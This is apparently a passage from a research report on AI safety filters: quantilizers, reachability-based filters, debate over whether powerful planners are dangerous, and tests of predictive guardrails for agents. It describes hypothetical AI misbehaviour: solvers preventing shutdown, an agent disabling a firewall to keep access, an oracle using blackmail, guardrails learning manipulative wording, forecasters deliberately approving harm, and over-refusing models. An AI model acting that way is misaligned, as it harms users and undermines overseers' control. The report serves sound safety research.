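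A better selection method cannot avoid the problem entirely. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) considers any method that chooses among a model's outputs using an imperfect score. It uses a number C to measure how far the desired outputs are from the model's usual ones. For a redrafting filter, C equals 1/q. When C is at least 16, any such selection method can fall short of the desired outputs by at least ¼ √(C × ε²). But a method can keep further selection from making the results worse. On a set of school mathematics problems, best of N first improved accuracy and then reduced it as N grew. The paper's own method limits the influence of high scores, and its accuracy did not fall as N grew.

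### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed capping the amount of selection in advance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that must make money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, a quantilizer, starts with a base distribution of actions, such as what people normally do, and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q instead of always taking the highest-scoring action.

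Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property that makes this useful. If D(a) is the probability of an action a in the base distribution, then

P(quantilizer picks a) ≤ D(a) / q

Suppose one in 10,000 notices written by human press officers does serious harm that the score doesn't measure. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes that harm at most once in 1,000 notices, no matter how badly the score misjudges it. With q = 0.001, the limit rises to one in ten. Taylor proved that if unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily bad but not arbitrarily good, no other way of choosing has a better guarantee for the same cap.

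A filter that redrafts until it gets one of the safest 10% of drafts is a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Ordinary filters instead fix the safety threshold, so q, the fraction of drafts that pass, varies. If only one draft in a million passes, the filter applies about 20 bits of selection, though no one chose that amount. Designers can prevent this by limiting the number of drafts. If the filter checks at most ten and sends nothing if none pass, no notice can become more than ten times as likely as it would be without the filter, a limit of about 3.3 bits.

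The cap applies to each choice separately, so if the bank uses a quantilizer with q = 0.1 on each of five days, a particular sequence of five notices can become 100,000 times as likely. The guarantee also depends on the base distribution being safe. According to a reply in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. For short texts, one could draw a hundred drafts from a model that imitates people and pick one of the best ten at random, but the model would still have to be trustworthy.

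Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games whose scores did not match what the designer wanted. In pinball, for example, a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximize the score exploited such flaws in all three games, and the quantilizers did better by the designer's standard. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in a game about a hopping robot, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. The cap prevented the worst exploitation, but there was little evidence that selecting within the cap was worth the added effort.

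### Knowing that a safe continuation exists

The critics have a better argument from control engineering than from any of these calculations. Engineers build safety filters, programs that monitor what a robot or vehicle is about to do and override it before it causes an accident. In their review *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out that a state can be unsafe before any accident happens, as when a drone is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. To certify a step as safe over time, a filter must therefore verify that a safe continuation exists.

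Suppose the bank has $50 million in spare cash and must not run out. On Monday, it can promise to publish its full accounts on Wednesday, or it can say nothing. The table shows amounts in millions of dollars and assumes that depositors react as badly as they plausibly could.

| Monday's choice | Cash left on Monday | Cash left on Wednesday, by the bank's next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Promise the accounts | 45 | Publish them: −15. Break the promise: −25 |
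| Say nothing | 30 | Make a short statement: 15. Say nothing: 5 |

A filter that evaluates only Monday ranks the promise higher, because it costs $5 million rather than $20 million. But after the promise, neither choice on Wednesday is safe. To detect this, the filter has to evaluate the bank's own later options as well as the depositors' reactions.

The general method, known as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, computes a safety value V for each situation x by working backwards from the last step:

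V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) }

Here g(x) is the current margin of safety, which for the bank is its spare cash. The system chooses u, the world responds with d, and f gives the next situation. A situation is safe if V is at least zero. Computing V is planning in the full sense, because the "min" over d finds the worst reaction and the "max" over u finds the system's best reply to it.

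*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) extends the method to conversations. In its example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl seems harmless, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave, so the safe answer specifies a microwave-safe bowl. The paper's filter plans against a "virtual adversary", which chooses the worst thing the person might plausibly do.

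This result applies to the least restrictive filter, which blocks a step only when no safe continuation exists. Nobody can compute that filter exactly for a large problem. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables, because the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values for each, six variables give a trillion situations.

A less ambitious filter needs only one continuation known to be safe. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that their guarantee holds for any fixed fallback, provided that the filter accurately predicts whether the fallback would keep the system safe and people stay within the assumed range of behaviour. Checking a fallback requires predicting its effects by forward simulation, but not searching over later outputs. One such fallback, used in the earlier example about follow-up notices, is for the bank to publish nothing after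 the notice under review. Here, a filter with that fallback certifies silence on Monday as safe, because silence on Wednesday still leaves $5 million.

This filter can be too cautious. If silence on Wednesday cost $35 million instead of $25 million, it would reject both of Monday's choices, even though a short statement on Wednesday would have kept the bank safe. Critics can therefore show that the most permissive filter must plan, but a filter can be useful without planning wherever a simple fallback is usually safe.

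### Is staying within bounds a dangerous aim?

A system that solves the full planning problem might still be harmless, because it has no task to complete and aims only to avoid crossing a line. Hsu and colleagues note that a robot can often satisfy such an aim by never moving. If the aim is to keep a bank solvent, for example, extra cash doesn't help once the bank is certain to stay solvent.

However, the equation requires more than that, because "max" means finding the largest margin, and the strictest versions require one that lasts forever against the worst that people might do. More cash increases the margin, and so does leaving depositors fewer ways to withdraw. A website failure that blocks every withdrawal would increase it greatly, just as it did for the Outcome Pump. If the system can affect its own operation, preventing people from switching it off may help too, since it can't protect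 the bank afterwards. The argument about instrumental goals therefore applies to a strong enough solver, even though its aim sounds modest.

Designers can reduce this pressure without giving up the filter. They can accept any fallback that keeps V above zero, rather than require the one with the highest V, and limit the filter's lookahead to a week. Most importantly, they can restrict what the fallback may do. For example, a solver that can only choose among ten approved notices cannot disable a website, however well it plans.

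Such restrictions are harder to keep when a filter has to act in open-ended situations. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that blocking an output is not always safe, because a car heading for an obstacle will hit it if its AI driver refuses to steer. They used reinforcement learning to train a guardrail that also takes corrective action. In one experiment, it advised a language model that was simulating a driver. The researchers told the guardrail which manoeuvre was safe, and it learned how to phrase the advice. When the driver responded only to urgent warnings, the guardrail emphasised the danger and put the recommended action in capital letters.

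That was good advice, and the guardrail was a small model in a simple simulation. But it chose its words for their effect on a listener, and the safety score measured only the distance to obstacles and the edge of the road, so it did not reward honesty. A much more capable guardrail, trained the same way to prevent bank runs, could learn that exaggeration or false reassurance works. The danger would then come from the recovery plan, which a filter that only vetoes does not have.

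### Whether the danger is in the search

The alignment researcher John Wentworth claims more broadly that a plan can be dangerous even if the system that found it never acts. The LessWrong writer Raemon paraphrased his argument in a dialogue, *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022). Wentworth asks the reader to imagine every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most plans near the top involve acquiring resources. Most ways of acquiring them conflict with human values, because those values are complicated and a plan is unlikely to respect them by chance. On this view, the problem lies in "the actual raw difficulty of the search", and people are mistaken to locate it in the AI that acts.

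Raemon suggests that a careful researcher could read the plans and reject the bad ones, which is an effect-based filter operated by a person. The objections in the dialogue are that the researcher may not recognise the bad plans and may have to read an enormous number before finding a good one. As an invented example, if one working plan in 1,024 is acceptable, and the researcher approves every acceptable plan and rejects 99% of the others, only about 9% of the approved plans are acceptable. The same accuracy would be more than enough for the bank, where nine in ten drafts are harmless before filtering.

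Wentworth's claim is therefore about where the drafts come from. It applies most strongly to a search that considers all possible plans and keeps whatever works, and much less to drafts from people or from a model that closely imitates them, because human plans already respect many human values without a filter.

Richard Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. He wrote that the argument clearly fails for beating a grandmaster at chess, and guessed that it also fails for solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He was willing to concede that it works for taking over the galaxy. But the argument has the same structure for every task, so something else must explain why curing cancer is more like taking over the galaxy than winning at chess. Ngo added that chess programs beat people easily because people are poorly adapted to abstract thinking. Less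 agentic systems, he suggested, might beat them at cancer research too.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, *Understanding AI*, 2026). He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). This supports Ngo's guess that an AI can help solve the problem without a dangerous plan, but it does not show that Claude did so without planning, or that curing cancer is similar.

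One commenter pointed out that chess and mathematics are safe because people can restrict the outputs to legal moves or to proofs, and easily verify that they have done so. In this report's terms, a form-based constraint is enough for both. A computer can check each step of a proof without forecasting what the proof will do to anyone. But a cancer treatment has to work in patients, and a bank notice has to work on depositors, so checking either one has to include its effects.

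The restriction to moves is essential even in chess. Another commenter imagined an oracle that could suggest anything likely to produce a win. It might tell the player to ask the grandmaster about a trip to Madrid, hinting at knowledge of an affair, so that the grandmaster loses on purpose. Ngo agreed that more agentic systems would do such tasks better, but argued that less agentic systems could still do them very well, so training for the task need not produce a more agentic system.

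A longer comment in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues that oracles cannot escape the problem on hard tasks, because the world is too unpredictable for a complete plan. Even in chess, nobody can write out a reply to every move in advance. A useful oracle must therefore either propose running a system that reasons as events unfold, or receive new observations itself and recommend one step at a time. In both cases, people have to make that ongoing reasoner safe. The commenter accepts that curing cancer might be an exception, if enough fast trial and error would find a cure.

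A bank filter works one step at a time too, but it doesn't have to invent the next step. That difference shrinks as acceptable drafts become rarer. If 81% of notices pass, the filter applies 0.3 bits of selection, and nearly all the steering comes from the drafting system. If only one proposed cancer treatment in a billion would pass, either the filter applies 30 bits or the drafting system has to be much better at finding treatments. The pass rate can roughly place tasks on Ngo's list, although nobody knows how many bits of selection are enough to be dangerous.

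## What tests of predictive guardrails have found

All of these calculations assume the filter's forecasts are mostly right, as premise 1 of the objection requires. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to measure how well language models predict consequences, and built predictive guardrails for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software and other tools).

### Judging a request by its wording

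Without a special guardrail, language models often judge a request by how it sounds. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to "kill" a Python process. Models often refuse to answer, even though "kill" here only means stopping a program.

To measure the problem, they wrote 600 requests, each with a background sentence and a question. The background sounded either alarming or innocent, and answering the question was either dangerous or harmless. A model that judges requests by their wording will answer dangerous questions when the background sounds innocent and refuse harmless ones when it sounds alarming.

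All 12 models made both mistakes, but in very different proportions. Gemma-3-12B answered 68.6% of the innocent-sounding dangerous requests and refused 18.5% of the alarming-sounding harmless ones. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 17.9% and 64.6%. Models that did better on one measure usually did worse on the other, as happens when developers make a model stricter without improving its judgement.

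Training on examples that reason about consequences helped only a little. It cut the share of dangerous requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered from 60.6% to 16.7%, but roughly doubled the share of harmless requests it refused, from 26.0% to 53.2%. Ordinary safety reasoning on the same prompts produced nearly the same result, with 19.5% of dangerous requests answered and 55.0% of harmless ones refused.

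The model's internal states apparently contained better information than its answers reflected. Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these states, using only requests whose wording and consequences matched. In the middle layers, the classifier could distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, even when wording and consequences conflicted, but its accuracy fell in the later layers. A network can therefore contain a fair estimate of an effect while its output depends on other factors, as happened in Leela's chess network. However, the estimate is crude, because the danger labels depend only on the question and not on the circumstances.

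### Four guardrails that look ahead

Four guardrails from 2026 explicitly forecast the consequences of an agent's actions. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main copy of Python to get one project running and breaks other software that needs the old version. In SafePred, a language model predicts what the screen will show after the next action and how the action will affect the rest of the task, and lists any safety policies the action would violate. If the risk score is too high, the agent receives an explanation and must propose something else, which makes SafePred a redrafting filter. The main version uses an existing model without further training, while a smaller version was trained on about 1,500 forecasts by larger models.

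Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) address the pursuit of power directly in *SafeMCP*. In their example, an agent with administrator access turns off a firewall to keep that access. SafeMCP predicts the situation each tool call would lead to and identifies the tools that could do irreversible harm in that situation. It hides those tools from the agent, and blocks the call itself if the predicted situation is already unsafe. The model behind it first learned to predict what follows each action in simulated tasks, then was trained on 2,000 worked examples. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct safety labels and correct lists of dangerous tools. The correct answers came from recorded tasks, so this training did not reward the model for changing what an agent did.

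Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, forecast further ahead. Their model reads the task so far, writes a summary of how the rest will go, and uses the summary to judge whether the task is safe. It trained on 75,180 examples from simulated tasks, with labels from GPT-5.5. The reward for a summary was

(1 − λ) × similarity to what really followed + λ × quality of the safety judgements based on it

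The guardrail worked best overall with λ = 0.5. With λ = 0, which rewards only similarity to the real future, the agent completed 35% of the harmless tasks on one benchmark instead of 68%. Scientist AI's predictor is trained only to give honest probabilities, whereas JANUS partly selects its forecasts for their effect on a judge. Because the correct judgements were fixed in advance, this selection rewards summaries that lead the judge to the right verdict, not summaries that change events.

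*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail for agents that operate phones. It screens the user's instruction first, then, before each tap, predicts the next screen in words and labels the action safe or unsafe. It was trained on 148,000 examples, including ordinary phone use, general safety questions and invented descriptions of risky taps.

| Guardrail | What it forecasts | Measure | Without it | With it |
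|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred | Next screen and later effects on the task | Web tasks that followed safety policies | 54.8% | 97.6% |
| SafeMCP | Next situation and dangerous tools | Simulated tasks that stayed safe | 42% | 99% |
| JANUS | Summary of the rest of the task | Harmful outcomes, average of four benchmarks | 39.7% | 7.1% |
| SeerGuard | Next phone screen | High-risk phone tasks that the agent completed | 43% | 13% |

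The SeerGuard percentages are calculated from the combined scores that Yu and colleagues report. The same scores imply that the agent went from refusing almost no low-risk tasks to refusing about 17% of them. With SafePred, by contrast, the agent's success rate on the web tasks rose from 63.1% to 97.6%. Each guardrail's developers ran its tests, and none of the tests used the strongest models of late 2026 as agents.

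### How much the forecasts contribute

A guardrail can improve safety for reasons unrelated to foresight, such as making an agent more cautious. Chen and colleagues' tests included 44 tasks with delayed risks, which forecasting should help with most. The agent followed the safety policies in 41 of these tasks without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. With a general safety prompt, it also followed them in all 44 but completed only one task. When asked to label individual actions as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the best guardrail without forecasts.

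JANUS provides better evidence because Xiong and colleagues varied only the forecast. Across three benchmarks, harmful outcomes occurred in 12.3% of cases when the trained model judged without a forecast and in 7.2% when it first wrote a summary of what it expected to happen next. Giving it a summary of what actually happened next lowered the figure to 5.2%, so the model's own forecasts provided about 70% of the benefit of perfect foresight. Some harm remained even with accurate summaries because the model still misjudged some of what it read.

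However, these forecasts depended on seeing most of the task. Harmful outcomes occurred in 28.0% of cases when the guardrail could read only the first quarter of the task, and in 17.5% when it could read the first half. On a benchmark about long-term planning, one guardrail that makes no forecasts did better than JANUS after the first quarter. Early warnings are the most useful because they leave the agent more ways to change course.

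Single-step forecasts are also often wrong. SeerGuard's model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next phone screen, compared with 83.2% for people and 50% for guessing. In a separate test on 102 risky and 102 safe phone tasks, it caught 79% of the risky ones, and about a third of its alarms were false.

Better prediction did not always improve the safety judgements either. Another model, trained from the same starting point only to predict phone screens, correctly answered slightly more questions about the next screen than the original model (71.4% against 70.2%). But it caught fewer of the risky tasks (51% against 64%). A guardrail has to identify which consequences are harmful as well as predict them.

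### Absent, advisory and binding forecasts

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined the whole process from forecast to action. They tested agents on digital office work, where the rules limit which tools and information an agent may use, and on simulated household tasks. Each agent worked in three settings:

- No forecast: the agent acts on its own judgement.
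- Advisory: the agent may ask for a forecast and may ignore it.
- Binding: a gate checks each proposed action, blocks it if the forecast risk is too high, and asks the agent for another.

In the main comparison, the same underlying model served as both agent and forecaster. The table gives scores out of 100 for the office work and the percentage of household tasks the agent completed with confirmed safety.

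| Model | Office safety: none, advisory, binding | Office completion: none, advisory, binding | Safe household success: none, advisory, binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 73.4, 85.1 | 83.6, 84.4, 82.4 | 23.0, 24.2, 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5, 70.1, 72.2 | 88.1, 88.2, 88.2 | 20.4, 20.0, 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 62.5, 74.5 | 85.7, 84.2, 77.3 | 28.3, 28.9, 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5, 75.1, 78.3 | 89.8, 83.3, 85.2 | 27.5, 22.0, 26.0 |

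Binding forecasts raised all four models' safety scores on office work by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but two of the models then completed noticeably less of the work. On household tasks, only Gemini clearly benefited. Advisory forecasts had no consistent effect. Small differences may be due to chance, since the Qwen agent scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three baselines without forecasts.

Agents that could request advisory forecasts did so in only 25% to 47% of the office tasks. They usually changed their next action after receiving one, but the recorded rate of turning an unsafe action into a safe one was between 0% and 20%. Some agents treated a favourable forecast as permission. For example, one prepared a compliance report, received a risk score of zero and filed the report without further checks. The evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

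Binding forecasts also increased the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) used per task. An average office task used about 850,000 tokens instead of 135,000, or 6.3 times as many, and household tasks used 3.15 times as many. The effect on cost depends on the design. Wang and colleagues found that SafeMCP reduced the total cost of one benchmark from $2.42 to $1.50, because its forecaster was a small, cheap model and the agent took fewer steps.

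### Forecasts several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues tested seven forecasting models on recorded tasks to assess the forecasts separately from how agents used them. Each model predicted whether the proposed action would break a rule and whether later actions would, up to the sixth action in office tasks and the third in household tasks.

When models had to forecast beyond the proposed action, their overall accuracy often stayed fairly stable, but several caught a much smaller share of the violations. Accuracy can stay stable while detection falls because violations are uncommon. If 10 actions in 100 break a rule, a forecaster that never gives a warning is right 90% of the time but catches no violations. Detection did not decline steadily for every model, and in the household setting some models recovered at later steps.

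Part of the decline may come from uncertainty about the agent's later actions more than from poor knowledge of effects. To predict whether the sixth action will break a rule, a forecaster must guess what the agent will do in the meantime as well as what the proposed action will cause.

### Corrupted forecasts and real consequences

Zhao and colleagues then damaged the forecasts on purpose. In one version, they replaced the explanation of the risk with unrelated text. In another, they reversed the whole forecast, so that dangerous actions appeared safe and safe ones dangerous. They also replaced the forecast with real evidence by running each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment. These are the office results for Qwen3.5-27B:

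| What the gate and the agent received | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal binding forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Real result from the sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

In the third row, the gate still had the original verdict on each action and only the explanation given to the agent was nonsense, so the result doesn't show that the forecasts were worthless. This agent did not need a sensible explanation to become safer, but it completed less of its work without one. For Gemini, unrelated explanations reduced both safety and completion.

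The reversed forecast did change the verdict. Most proposed actions are safe, so a reversed gate blocks most of them. This probably explains the high safety score, since an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety in this condition but 4.7 for completion. A guardrail's safety score therefore means little unless the agent also completes its tasks.

Replacing normal forecasts with an action's real consequences, observed in a sandbox, made a large difference for only one of the three models. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, while Qwen and GLM did slightly worse. The sandbox shows what a single action does, but a harmless action can still lead to a harmful one later.

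In one household case, redrafting let through an action that the guardrail had already rejected. An agent wanted to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch, so it proposed the same action again. This time the forecaster put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, and the guardrail allowed the action even though the strip was still live. The task failed its safety check.

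### What this means for the dispute

The experiments show that one model can forecast while another chooses the actions. In SafePred's main tests, Qwen3-Max made the forecasts and GPT-4o chose the actions. Zhao and colleagues also tested their Qwen agent with forecasters from two other model families. Binding forecasts from these models raised the agent's safety on office tasks by 2.7 and 3.7 points, compared with 8.3 points when Qwen made its own forecasts.

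Separate modules do not necessarily have different abilities. All these forecasters came from general-purpose language models, which can also act as agents when a program gives them tools and a goal. As with Yudkowsky's red and blue cars, they may be able to plan even if the guardrail never uses them to plan. Nobody examined whether the forecasters searched for good plans internally, so the experiments do not test premise 2 directly.

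The forecasts are also not accurate enough to meet the condition in premise 1. A forecaster that misses a fifth of risky phone tasks, or most violations when predicting several steps ahead, may be useful, but its good behaviour cannot refute the critics' claim that much more accurate forecasters must be dangerous. The failures do not support the critics either, since mistaken forecasts and agents' misuse of forecasts explain the reported cases without any hidden goal.

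The tasks were also easier than the bank's in one respect, because the guardrails mostly had to forecast what software, tools and household objects would do, whereas the bank has to forecast how people will react to its notice and to one another. Forecasting contests rarely test this either. Unlike the Scientist AI guardrail, these four mostly check whether an action is unsafe, without comparing it with doing nothing.

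### Testing a more accurate forecaster

A forecaster that met the condition in premise 1 would need tests for more than accuracy. Researchers could give it the same proposed actions twice, once from old records and once in live use, where its verdict determines whether an action is carried out. A forecaster that only predicts should make similar errors in both. If its errors in live use tend to allow actions that make later events easier to predict, it may be steering events.

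Another test would pair every forecaster with every agent. If a forecaster misses more violations by agents built on its own model than by equally capable agents built on others, it is not an independent check on the agents that share its model. The small comparison by Zhao and colleagues already has part of this design. Researchers should also count how many drafts the gate rejects before it accepts one, and check whether accepted actions become more harmful as that number rises. Activation patching, which revealed look-ahead in chess networks, could help show whether a forecaster compares possible verdicts by their consequences.

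Rare deception would be difficult to find at current error rates. If a forecaster deliberately approved one harmful action in a thousand, a test with 102 harmful cases, like SeerGuard's, would include no deliberate approvals about 90% of the time. About 3,000 harmful cases would give a 95% chance of at least one. But a forecaster with SeerGuard's miss rate would also make about 620 unintentional errors on those cases, and three deliberate errors would be almost impossible to pick out among them. If better forecasting reduced the unintentional errors to five, researchers could investigate every error individually.
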